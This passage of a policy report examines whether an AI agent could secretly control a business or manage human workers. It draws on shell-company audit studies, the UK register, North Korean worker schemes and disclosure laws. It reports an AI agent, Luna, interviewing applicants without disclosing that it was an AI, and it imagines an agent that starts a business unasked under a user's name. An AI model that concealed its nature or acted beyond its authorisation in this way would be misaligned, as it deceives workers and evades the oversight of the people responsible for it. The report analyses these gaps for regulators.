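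Findings about weak checks apply fairly well to AI. A firm that asks for no identification can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to it, and a stand-in's name on a register misleads an officer no matter who instructs the stand-in. Findings about how hidden people eventually get caught apply less well, because people have accomplices who talk and homes police can search.

### Asking for a company by email

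For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants who each wanted a shell company, which is a company with no real business of its own. Starting in about 2010, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. Nearly all the emails asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed, but the researchers never bought a company.

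They assigned different versions of the email at random, so differences in the answers should reflect the wording. They counted identification as proper only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport. The table excludes a separate American sample and shows the results for the main versions as shares of all emails sent.

| What the email said | Firm asked for proper identification | Firm offered a company with no identification |
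|---|---|---|
| The consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| The same, and mentioned FATF's identification rule | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, and mentioned the rule and possible penalties | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| The same, and offered to pay extra for confidentiality | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| The consultant worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption | 15.2% | 8.9% |
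| The consultant came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia | 15.3% | 5.4% |

The remaining firms asked for weaker identification, refused or didn't answer. Of all the replies, 48 per cent fell short of the international standard and 22 per cent contained no request for identification.

Reminding firms of the rule made no clear difference. In the American sample, though, offers without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent when the inquiry mentioned the Internal Revenue Service. Firms in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms to get an untraceable company in a tax haven, but only about eight in a rich country. Because poorer countries also did better than rich ones, Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries could enforce the rule but choose not to.

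About half the emails outside the American sample got no answer, but wariness of suspicious customers probably explains little of the silence. The researchers later sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90 per cent of those that had never replied ignored that too.

The experiment is unusually relevant to Case C because the customers didn't exist. Each firm had only an email to go on, which an AI agent could have written. The results measure only offers, so some firms might still have asked for a passport before finishing the paperwork. Others plainly would not have, including one that had told the researchers in an earlier exercise that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

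### Did a decade of new rules help?

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compare the two rounds:

| Response | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Company offered with no identification | 8.7% | 10% |
| Weaker identification requested | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Proper identification requested | 9.7% | 5.6% |
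| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| No answer | 60.5% | 61.9% |

The firms in the second round were not all the same as those in the first, so the apparent decline may not be real, but the figures show no clear improvement either. Findley and colleagues acknowledge that the most important reforms may have come before the first round. The test also could not measure the effect of public ownership registers. These required no proof of identity at the time, and the British register had accepted a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven".

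Banks did not do much better in a related experiment. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the same three researchers formed 12 real companies and sought accounts for them from 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. Papers from any representative, who at Harbour Goods could be the worker, would apparently have been enough.

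The banks refused or ignored more of the companies that suggested a risk of terrorist financing. According to a summary of the published version, *Banking Bad* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2025), the effects of risk were small and promises of higher revenue hardly swayed the banks. Greed therefore seems a poor explanation for the weak checks. A bank that follows a fixed list of questions would produce much the same results.

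### Who is on the British register?

Companies House (2025), the British registrar, told a parliamentary committee that 15 to 20 per cent of companies probably had incorrect information on the register, with the true figure likely near the top of that range. The estimate includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

Open Ownership's *Insights from the UK's People with Significant Control register* finds that about 20 per cent of entities had declared no individual owner. Some had good reasons, such as having a British parent company that files its own details. A companion page, *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, describes one person who was listed as the beneficial owner of 1,296 entities and whom earlier investigations had linked to a seller of ready-made companies.

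Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) counts companies that name a foreign company as their controller. The law allows this only in a few situations, such as when the foreign company is listed on a stock exchange. The think tank believes that most of the 50,000 entries break the law, though many may be innocent errors, since the registrar's website accepted them without a warning.

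An AI-run company with no human controller would therefore not stand out much. If it truthfully reported that nobody qualified as its controller, it would be reporting the same thing as roughly a fifth of the companies on the register. If it listed a stand-in, an officer would have to find out what that person actually did to detect the false entry.

Lemixton Solutions, a British company, held millions of dollars in Uzbek state contracts. Since 2018, the register had named a 71-year-old woman from Kent as its only director, shareholder and controller. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* reports that when reporters asked about the contracts, her son's corporate services firm explained that she was a nominee. She had given a client power of attorney over the company, and neither she nor the firm knew about the contracts. She resigned at once.

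In another case, the listed controller of a surrogacy business was an airport driver in Georgia. He told reporters that he controlled it but couldn't answer questions about it just then. Within a week, the business removed him from the register.

Both people were real, and both entries gave a correct name. Finance Uncovered argues that most disputes over the register are about who has control, which an identity check does not test.

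### What happens to companies that don't comply?

British courts have imposed small fines for failing to declare a company's controllers. The Insolvency Service (2025) counts 761 convictions for this between 2018 and July 2025, on a register of more than five million companies. The fines totalled £398,885, or about £524 per conviction, which someone using a company to hide a fortune could treat as a minor expense.

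Banks and other regulated firms must also tell the registrar when its records don't match what they know about a customer. Between January 2024 and March 2025, Companies House received 117,714 of these reports. It resolved 13,825 discrepancies, but gave up on 21,195 cases after the company failed to respond or update its records. Another 54,799 reports were waiting to be dealt with. The company in Case B could easily fail to respond too, because its founder doesn't read his messages.

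Penalties work even less well against people abroad. Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director are 17× more likely to show* (2025) finds that 900,000 British companies have only foreign directors, and describes those directors as untouchable in practice. These companies are 17 times more likely to show signs of fraud, though such signs are well short of proof. This suggests that enforcement depends on having somebody the authorities can reach. An AI that controlled a company would be at least as hard to punish as a director overseas.

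Foreign entities that own British land face larger fines. Since 2022, they have had to declare their beneficial owners on a separate register. By March 2026 the registrar had issued 445 penalty notices, worth £23 million, for failing to register, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. Even a complete entry may reveal little to the public. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) estimates that at least 27 per cent of the registered entities were part of trust structures, which kept the property's beneficial owners out of public view.

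### Has identity verification changed this?

Identity verification, which became compulsory for new directors and controllers in November 2025, has prompted people to tidy up the register. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) records 18,200 changes to controllers in the fortnight after it began, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Applications to close companies rose by 24 per cent over the following months. Some of those people may have been stand-ins who didn't want to verify their identity, but the figures don't separate them from owners catching up on paperwork.

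Many others missed their deadlines. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that the registrar sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, when 183,000 controllers were in default. Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of controllers had confirmed their verified identity by the end of June. Those figures include people whose deadlines had not yet arrived. The transition period ended on 17 November 2026, and the registrar can now pursue those who remain unverified, although its own fines are capped at £2,000.

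In the year to March 2026, Companies House shared intelligence or made referrals to the Insolvency Service on 231 cases. These led to 19 investigations, and courts wound up five active companies that Companies House had referred.

The largest case in the report concerns three linked firms that helped register more than 11,000 British companies for overseas clients, mainly in China. The firms carried out no money-laundering checks. Thousands of the companies had no real presence in Britain, and unopened post for many of them piled up at a single address. The High Court shut down the three firms. Investigators could see from the scale of the operation and the unopened post that something was wrong, without knowing who controlled each company. They would have much less to notice with a single small business like Harbour Goods.

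### Scottish limited partnerships

A limited partnership has at least one partner who runs the business and is liable for its debts, and others who only invest. In Scotland, unlike in England, such a partnership is a legal person separate from its partners. The Law Society of Scotland (2018) explains that this separate status makes it easier for the real controllers to hide their identity. Many pension and investment funds use these partnerships lawfully, but one money-laundering scheme used them to move billions of pounds out of Russia.

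Five frontmen were responsible for more than half of the 6,800 Scottish limited partnerships registered between January 2016 and mid-May 2017. By June 2017, 17,000 partnerships, over half of the total, shared ten addresses.

Since 2017, Scottish limited partnerships have had to declare their controllers or risk daily fines. More than eight months later, over 7,000 had not complied, and the authorities had only written to them, according to The Ferret's *Government spends just £13,000 on corporate transparency 'crack-down'*. Parallel Parliament's *Scottish Limited Partnerships* (2022) quotes a minister's answer that the courts had imposed one fine, of £210, in five years. Enforcement has since increased a little. In 2023–24, prosecutors obtained five convictions under the controller rules and 45 for missing annual statements.

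The rules may still have deterred some people. AMLC, a Dutch anti-money-laundering centre, notes that new partnership registrations fell significantly after 2017, although a few companies and individuals still registered most of the partnerships in bulk.

Companies can be partners too, and 93 per cent of active Scottish limited partnerships have at least one corporate partner, according to information that the partnerships supply only when they register. An officer who looked up the partners of Harbour Goods might therefore find two more companies to look up. Reforms that will require more details about partners were not yet in force in June 2026, and Spotlight on Corruption found no timetable for extending identity verification to limited partnerships. If an AI controlled the corporate partners, the partnership's declaration of its controllers would be the main place where a human's name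 should appear, but the authorities have hardly enforced that declaration.

### The American record

The United States has almost no record of enforcing its ownership register. FinCEN does not seem to have fined anyone under the Corporate Transparency Act before the rollback. Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report, and the court injunctions began the month before, so nobody can say how many hidden owners the register would have caught.

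American authorities have punished banks and exchanges far more severely. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed in November 2023 to pay more than $4 billion, partly because it had let many customers open accounts with little more than an email address. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failures in its controls, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Over six years, it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume outside its automatic monitoring. One group had moved more than $470 million through the bank and given gift cards to employees who helped.

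These penalties give banks a strong reason to have working checks, but they don't show how many hidden controllers the checks find.

The Danske Bank case shows how checks can fail until an employee speaks up. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who worked for the bank in Estonia, compared a British partnership's account with its filing at Companies House. The filing described a business with almost no activity, but large sums were passing through the account. The register helped reveal this only because he checked the false entry against the account. He reported it internally, and later inquiries found that about €200 billion of foreign customers' money had passed through the branch, much of it suspicious. In 2022 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

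### Remote workers directed from North Korea

The closest parallel to dealing with a hidden AI is hiring someone who secretly works for North Korea. Such workers got remote IT jobs under other people's names, and helpers in the United States made the workers appear to live there. The North Korean government took much of their pay. Fortune (2025) puts the country's income from such schemes at up to $600 million a year.

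| People sentenced | Known scale | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 US companies | 8.5 years |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 US companies and at least 80 stolen identities | 9 years, and 7 years and 8 months |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate cases | US companies that had sent laptops to the men's homes | 18 months each |

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes the Wangs' scheme, which brought in more than $5 million, and The Washington Times (2026) reports their sentences. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports that the employers in the last row thought their staff were at the defendants' homes. In another case, from Georgia, the Justice Department found that companies had paid about $1.28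 million in salaries, nearly all of which went overseas. Two of the American helpers earned only a few thousand dollars each.

The employers had names, addresses and often months of satisfactory work, so they had little reason to ask who was directing their staff. Some learned the truth from a computer security alert. KnowBe4, a security training company, interviewed an applicant by video four times in 2024 and ran a background check, which came back clean because he used a real person's identity. Its security team caught him when his new laptop started loading malicious software. Other employers found out when workers stole company data and demanded money, which the Justice Department says the FBI has repeatedly warned about.

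Physical evidence also mattered. When federal agents searched Chapman's Arizona home in 2023, they found more than 90 laptops. The investigations then seem to have built on one another, since investigators who knew the pattern could look for it elsewhere. The Justice Department lists major actions in January, June and November 2025 and in April 2026. One set of announcements covered five guilty pleas and more than $15 million in forfeiture actions.

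The North Korean cases differ from Harbour Goods because the worker was deceiving the employer, which owned the laptop and could have its security staff inspect it. At Harbour Goods, the freelancer would be the one deceived about who directs her work. She can't examine her client's computers and may see only its messages and her Friday payment, so she is much less likely to discover the deception than an employer with a security team.

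### What gives a hidden controller away?

In the cases above, people usually discovered the controller through evidence from outside the identity check. An AI controller would leave some of the same evidence.

| Source of exposure | Example | Would an AI leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| An informant | The employee at Danske Bank | Only if a human knew about it |
| Leaked files | The Panama Papers | Yes, as messages and logs, which may name no human |
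| Payments | Salaries sent overseas | Yes, at least as far as an account |
| Physical presence | Laptops in a house in Arizona | Only through people and property, such as the storage unit |
| Questions to the listed person | The nominee in Kent | Yes, if the company has listed a stand-in |

Losing informants would probably hurt investigators most. A criminal has partners, employees and sometimes a former spouse, and prosecutors can offer a helper a lighter sentence for naming the person in charge. The worker at Harbour Goods could tell the police everything she knows without bringing them any closer to the founder, let alone to the AI. In Case A, by contrast, many people at the firm know about the AI agent, and any of them could mention it.

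Leaks might be more useful against a hidden AI than against a hidden human. The Panama Papers, which ICIJ published in 2016, exposed the owners of thousands of companies because a law firm had kept their files. An AI agent can leave a far fuller record, though somebody still has to obtain it. That record can include the exact instruction to rent the unit, which a human manager might have given over the phone, leaving nothing in writing.

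Repetition can also expose hidden controllers. Investigators noticed five frontmen behind thousands of partnerships and large amounts of post at one address. An AI agent that set up hundreds of similar businesses could leave the same kind of pattern, much as automated accounts on RentAHuman posted jobs with nearly identical titles. An agent that ran a single small shop would not leave such a pattern.

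No publicly known enforcement action has treated an AI as the hidden controller of a company or an account. AI has appeared in these cases as a tool. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its model Claude to pass job interviews and then do the technical work, which some of them seemed unable to do alone. Claude did much of the work, but humans chose the employers and collected the wages.

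The lack of a case is only weak evidence that there has been nothing to find, because an investigation into a company usually stops when it reaches a human who can be charged or made to pay. In Case B, that human would be the founder, and the officer could close the file without recording who or what had run the founder's business.

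## Must anyone tell the worker or the customer that an AI is in charge?

EU law often requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply conversational AI systems there have had to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. American workers mostly depend on narrower state laws, under which they are more likely to learn the name of the business that hired them than that software manages them. In both places, the landlord of the storage unit is less likely to be told than the worker, because he deals only with her.

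Harbour Goods may owe the worker information because it hired her. The worker may have to tell the landlord whom she is acting for, and the company that built the AI manager may have to notify anyone who exchanges messages with it. Agency law imposes no general duty of this kind, so each must come from a statute.

### A name on the contract

Three American states require a business that hires a freelancer to give her a written contract with its name and mailing address.

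| | New York | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| Minimum pay | $800 | $500 | $250 |
| Work covered | Most services | Most services | Listed professional services, such as design, writing and photography |

Under all three laws, the minimum applies to the total that the same client pays over 120 days. If the worker earns $200 a week, she reaches the Illinois minimum in the third week, when the AI manager asks her to rent the unit, and the New York minimum a week later. California's law probably wouldn't cover her, because running errands isn't among the services it lists.

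Only a legal person can be the hiring party, so the contract should name the firm in Case A and the founder or his company in Case B. None of the three laws requires the contract to name the worker's manager or mention that the manager is software. In Case C, an AI agent could produce a proper-looking contract in the name of Harbour Goods, with the address of a user who knew nothing about it.

The penalties are small and hard to collect from a hidden client. A freelancer who asked for a contract and didn't get one can claim $250 in New York and $1,000 in California. But she has to claim the money from the hiring party, and the contract she didn't get should have included that party's name and address.

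European employees have a similar right. A 2019 EU directive on working conditions requires employers to state the "identities of the parties" in writing within a week of the first working day. It doesn't cover people who are genuinely self-employed, and countries may exclude jobs that average three hours a week or less. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly protects freelancers, since any business that collects their personal data must normally tell them who it is.

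### Must she be told that software manages her?

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring this disclosure. A digital labour platform must tell people who work through it, including the self-employed, which automated systems monitor or make decisions about them. It must also explain significant decisions, according to Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, add that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

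Harbour Goods probably isn't a digital labour platform. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a platform organises people's work as an essential part of a service that its customers request. A food delivery app does this, but a shop that pays someone to store its stock does not. The website where the worker found the job may qualify, but it would only have to describe its own software, such as a program that ranks freelancers. It wouldn't have to find out whether a client's manager was an AI.

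Most platform workers can't rely on the directive yet either, because a directive doesn't bind private businesses until a country puts it into national law. Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Lithuania seems to be the fourth, judging by the countries linked to the story in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

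Older European law already covers some of this. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not yet put the directive into law, so the fine presumably rests on the GDPR. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) points employers to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A business has to tell people about such decisions. But if a human genuinely reviews each one, as Andon Labs says happened before it dismissed Luna's employee, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

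The EU's AI Act will go further. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires employers to tell workers before using a "high-risk" AI system at the workplace. High-risk systems include many that select applicants, evaluate workers or decide on dismissals, so an AI manager that hires people and judges their work would almost certainly count. The article also requires notice to anyone about whom a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions, which should include freelancers and applicants.

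The Article 26 duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. Until then, employers keep any existing duties to inform and consult their workforce, as the European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms. In Germany, for example, an employer must tell the works council, a body that employees elect, about plans to use AI in work processes, but that rule would not help a freelancer with no colleagues.

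### American notices about AI in hiring

Illinois has the broadest American notice rule for employees. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has required an employer to notify employees if it uses AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. The firm in Case A would therefore have to tell its Illinois employees about an AI agent that hires and directs them. An employee who gets no notice can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights.

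The Illinois rule may not cover someone in the worker's position. A genuine freelancer isn't an employee and probably has no right to the notice. It's also unclear whether applicants have that right, because the statute uses the word "employee" where it sets out the duty, although a notice about recruitment would do little good after the hiring was over.

An older Illinois law covers only video interviews. According to the law firm Hunton, an employer that uses AI to analyse these interviews must disclose this, explain how the AI works and obtain the applicant's consent, but the law doesn't specify how an applicant could enforce it. The law was written for software that studies a recording of a person's face and answers, so it wouldn't cover an AI that conducts an interview by text message or phone.

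New York City requires employers to give candidates at least ten business days' notice before they use certain automated tools to screen them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found 17 possible problems at the same companies. There may be few complaints because employers don't give the notice, which leaves applicants unaware that there is anything to complain about.

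From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require certain businesses to notify people before using software to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions about employment or independent contracting. The rules apply mainly to large businesses and to those that trade in a lot of personal data, so a small company like Harbour Goods would probably be exempt.

### When must the worker name her client?

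The worker does not have to tell the landlord about Harbour Goods, but legislators have created exceptions where officials or the public have a particular interest in knowing who someone is acting for.

Suppose the AI manager pays the worker to meet a congressional aide and argue against a tax on warehouses. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, she must identify her client if the aide asks at the meeting. If lobbying becomes a substantial part of her work for Harbour Goods and her pay is high enough, she or her firm must also register and name the client in a public filing. The maximum civil fine is $200,000, and someone who breaks the law knowingly and corruptly can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutions are very rare. Congress added the criminal provision in 2007, and the first person prosecuted under it was the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, who pleaded guilty in 2020.

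An AI can't be the client under that Act. A client is a "person or entity" that retains a lobbyist, and the definition of that phrase lists individuals, companies, associations and other organisations, but not software. The worker would therefore have to name the firm in Case A, and in Case B the founder's company, or the founder if he had none. In Case C there might be no client in the legal sense, even though somebody's money was paying for the meeting. If the AI agent controlled a validly formed company, that company would be the client, and the filing would look ordinary.

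The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a person abroad or an organisation based abroad. The Act defines a "person" as an individual or a combination of individuals, so an AI agent running on a server in another country isn't a foreign principal, but a foreign firm that uses it is. The Act covers indirect as well as direct control by a foreign principal.

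Wilful violations of the Act carry up to five years in prison, but in February 2025 the US Attorney General told prosecutors to limit criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. A worker who honestly believed she was posting advertisements for an American shop would have a good defence anyway, because she wouldn't have acted wilfully.

A company bidding for an American federal contract generally has to state whether another entity owns or controls it, and to name its immediate and highest-level owners. These questions cover only entities, so even the founder in Case B need not be named. Two companies that own each other and follow software would have trouble identifying a "highest-level" owner. A company that answers falsely could be prosecuted or lose the contract, but a truthful answer wouldn't reveal who or what prepared the bid.

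All three sets of rules depend on somebody knowing who the client is. They were designed for a lobbyist or contractor who knows this and may want to keep it quiet. The worker at Harbour Goods may be willing to tell the aide everything and still give a name that an AI agent invented.

### Notices from the AI itself

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design conversational AI systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). This requirement doesn't depend on what the worker knows or whether the founder is paying attention. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name.

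The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments did not change that date, but they gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate rule on marking AI-generated content.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to inform someone that they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant", since human assistants exist too. The AI must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. A text message from the worker's manager would adequately inform the worker if it began by plainly stating that an AI wrote it.

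A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is an AI. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". It also notes that people may know AI agents exist without recognising one. A marketplace like RentAHuman therefore couldn't rely on its slogan alone to qualify for the exception.

The Commission's guidelines go beyond the text of Article 50 by saying that AI agents should disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This would give the worker both facts she is missing. But the guidelines aren't binding, the article mentions only the first fact, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A provider that labelled its product as an AI but left out the user's name would have a reasonable defence.

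Who has the duty under Article 50(1) depends on who built the AI manager. If the firm in Case A developed it in-house, the firm is the provider and has the duty. If the firm bought a finished product, the seller has the duty, and the firm, as deployer, has no equivalent one. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* therefore directs employers to a different part of Article 50, which covers deepfakes and certain published texts.

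This division has an unexpected advantage in Cases B and C, because a notice that the seller has built into the product still appears if the founder stops reading his messages or if no human knowingly set up the business. A user who asked for help with his inbox for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer under the Act, but his AI's provider still has its own duties. The name attached to the notice is less dependable. An AI agent that had started Harbour Goods unasked might tell the worker that it was acting for that user, even though he had never heard of her.

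Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. The worker could complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. No fine under Article 50(1) seems to be publicly known yet, but the rule has applied for only four months.

### What do American bot laws add?

American bot laws mostly protect shoppers and voters. California's law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law, but there is no well-known case of it doing so.

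The worker could argue that this law covers her, because she sells her services to Harbour Goods and the bot persuaded her to make the sale. But she would have to show that someone intended to mislead her about what she was dealing with and to deceive her about the content of the messages. In Case A, an instruction from the firm to give the AI manager a human name and never correct anyone would be good evidence of that intent. In Case B, the founder may not have thought about it at all.

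Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the customer clearly asks. Some licensed professionals must disclose it in high-risk dealings even if nobody asks. Maine forbids businesses from using a chatbot in a way that might make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they disclose that it isn't. Either law could help a customer who asks Harbour Goods about a late parcel, but neither was written for the workers who pack the parcels.

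Under American phone rules, a person called by an AI may learn which business is behind it. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under federal law on automated calls. Its rules require messages in such voices to begin by identifying the responsible business, but don't require them to mention AI.

A customer who never talks to the AI may not be told about it under any of these laws. In the EU, an online shop must give its name and address before a sale, so a customer of Harbour Goods would know whom to sue. If she buys a lamp without any conversation, Article 50(1) doesn't apply. The Commission points out that consumer law may require a seller to disclose AI when it is a main feature of the service, as with a virtual coach. It would be hard to argue that the AI that ordered the lamp for the shop is a main feature of what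 she bought.

### The landlord never speaks to the AI

Suppose the AI manager wants to ask a landlord in the EU whether a unit is dry and whether it can be accessed on Sundays. If the AI messages him directly, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies and he should learn that an AI wrote the message. He has no such right if the AI sends the message to the worker and she copies it into her own email.

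The Commission's guidelines require the notice only for "direct" interaction with an AI. They exclude cases in which another person passes on the AI's output, such as a customer service representative who uses AI to help write replies. They also warn providers against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid the notice, so a company would not escape it by having an employee approve every message unread. The worker is a harder case because she deals with the landlord herself and can answer his questions, but on this point she contributes only her name and email address.

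A regulator might try to treat the worker as part of the AI's delivery system, particularly if she forwards everything word for word. That would stretch the ordinary meaning of "direct", and it wouldn't cover cases where she makes a phone call or signs the rental agreement herself. She isn't the provider, and following the firm's instructions doesn't make her a separate deployer. The AI Act therefore doesn't require anyone to tell the landlord that an AI is in charge.

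The same gap can affect workers. The firm in Case A could have a human supervisor read the AI manager's decisions to the staff. No worker would interact directly with the AI, so Article 50(1) wouldn't apply. The duties in Article 26 apply when a high-risk system is used on workers or helps make decisions about them, even if they never interact with it. From December 2027, the staff should therefore learn about the AI. The landlord still won't learn about it, because nobody is using AI to evaluate him.

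### Did Luna have to tell applicants?

American rules written specifically for AI probably don't require anyone to tell the worker or the customer that an AI is in charge. Luna interviewed applicants for the San Francisco shop by phone, often without disclosing that it was an AI. California's bot law covers online communications aimed at sales or votes, so it fits a phone interview for a job poorly and the online advertisements only a little better. The state's new privacy notices don't begin until 2027 and may not apply to a company as small as Andon Labs. The federal phone rules might have required Luna to name the company at the start of a call it made, but not to say that it was an AI. If the shop had been in Chicago, the Illinois notice rule would probably have applied. The answer is clearer in the EU, where Andon Labs would now have to make sure that Mona, its AI agent at the Stockholm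 café, told each new applicant at the start of the call that it was an AI. The company couldn't easily rely on the AI Act's research exemption, which covers only systems used solely for scientific research, because the café is also a business with paying customers and salaried baristas.

### Is a general duty worth its costs?

Luna explained that mentioning AI in the advertisement would deter good applicants, which is a fairly strong argument for a duty to tell workers. The worker at Harbour Goods also takes on risks that depend on whether an AI is in charge, since in Case C she may have nobody to reimburse her for the rent.

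Businesses can fairly reply that disclosure may cost them many sales. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to about 6,200 customers of a financial company. The chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when it didn't disclose what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80 per cent when it did so at the start of the call. The customers who knew may have turned down an offer that suited them. But the result also shows how much the seller gained from customers not knowing, which weakens it as evidence for a right to stay silent.

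Job applicants may be less put off by an AI than Luna assumed. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of those offered a choice between a human and an AI interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about an AI that could also dismiss them. But it does suggest that a shop could disclose the AI in its job advertisement and still find staff.

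Employers also worry about where such a duty would stop. Nobody expects a manager to disclose that she used a spreadsheet to plan the rota, and if the duty covered every email an AI had helped to write, workers would get so many notices that they would stop reading them. The Commission acknowledges this risk, which it calls "banner blindness". Limiting the duty to AI that hires or dismisses people, or sets their tasks or pay, would avoid most of the unnecessary notices.

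A different objection, from privacy advocates, is that enforcing a bot law can expose anonymous human users. An early draft of California's law would have made online platforms investigate reports of unlabelled bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that anonymous users would then have to prove they were human, perhaps by giving up their anonymity. Legislators removed that requirement. The concern seems much weaker for a client that hires and pays people, because the worker has a good claim to know who owes her money.

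Naming the person behind an AI is more intrusive than labelling the AI. A collector who sends a friend to buy a painting may lawfully withhold her name. If she sends an AI agent instead, the Commission's guidelines would have it disclose whom it is acting for, which might raise the price. There seems to be little reason for her to lose her privacy by using software, provided that the gallery knows it is dealing with an AI and somebody identifiable is bound to pay. If told only that the agent is an AI, the gallery could still ask for a name or refuse to sell.

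The strongest case is therefore for a duty to tell the worker. Before she accepts the job, she needs to know that an AI will direct her and which legal person will pay her. A similar duty to tell every landlord, supplier and courier would cost more and achieve less, since most of them care mainly about being paid. Once the worker knew, she could give a true answer to any landlord who cared enough to ask, which she can't do at present.

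## Can digital credentials link an AI agent to a responsible person?

A digital credential can link an AI agent to a responsible person if that person is willing to be identified and somebody checks the credential. The credential is an electronic record with a signature that others can verify. Engineers have designed credentials that would let a work platform confirm which firm sent an AI agent and what the firm allows it to do. By December 2026, most work on these credentials dealt with AI agents inside a single organisation or at an online checkout, so it would not cover the worker or the landlord.

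A credential would be useful to the worker at Harbour Goods only if it proved that her manager is an AI and also proved who authorised the AI, what it may do and when its authorisation ends. The notice that EU law now often requires covers only the fact that her manager is an AI.

### An ID for each AI agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set out the first full proposal. They would give an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

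The ID would consist of a unique string of characters and some information about the AI. That information could include documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any agent that created the AI or that the AI created. The company that runs the AI for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID, and the services the AI contacts would check it.

Before relying on an AI agent's ID, a service would have to know that nobody had altered it, that the company it names had issued it, and that the agent hadn't copied it from another AI. Digital signatures can reveal an alteration or a false issuer. To prevent copying, the company also has to tie the ID to what that particular agent sends. The service must then decide whether to trust the company, because a signature can't show whether the company is trustworthy.

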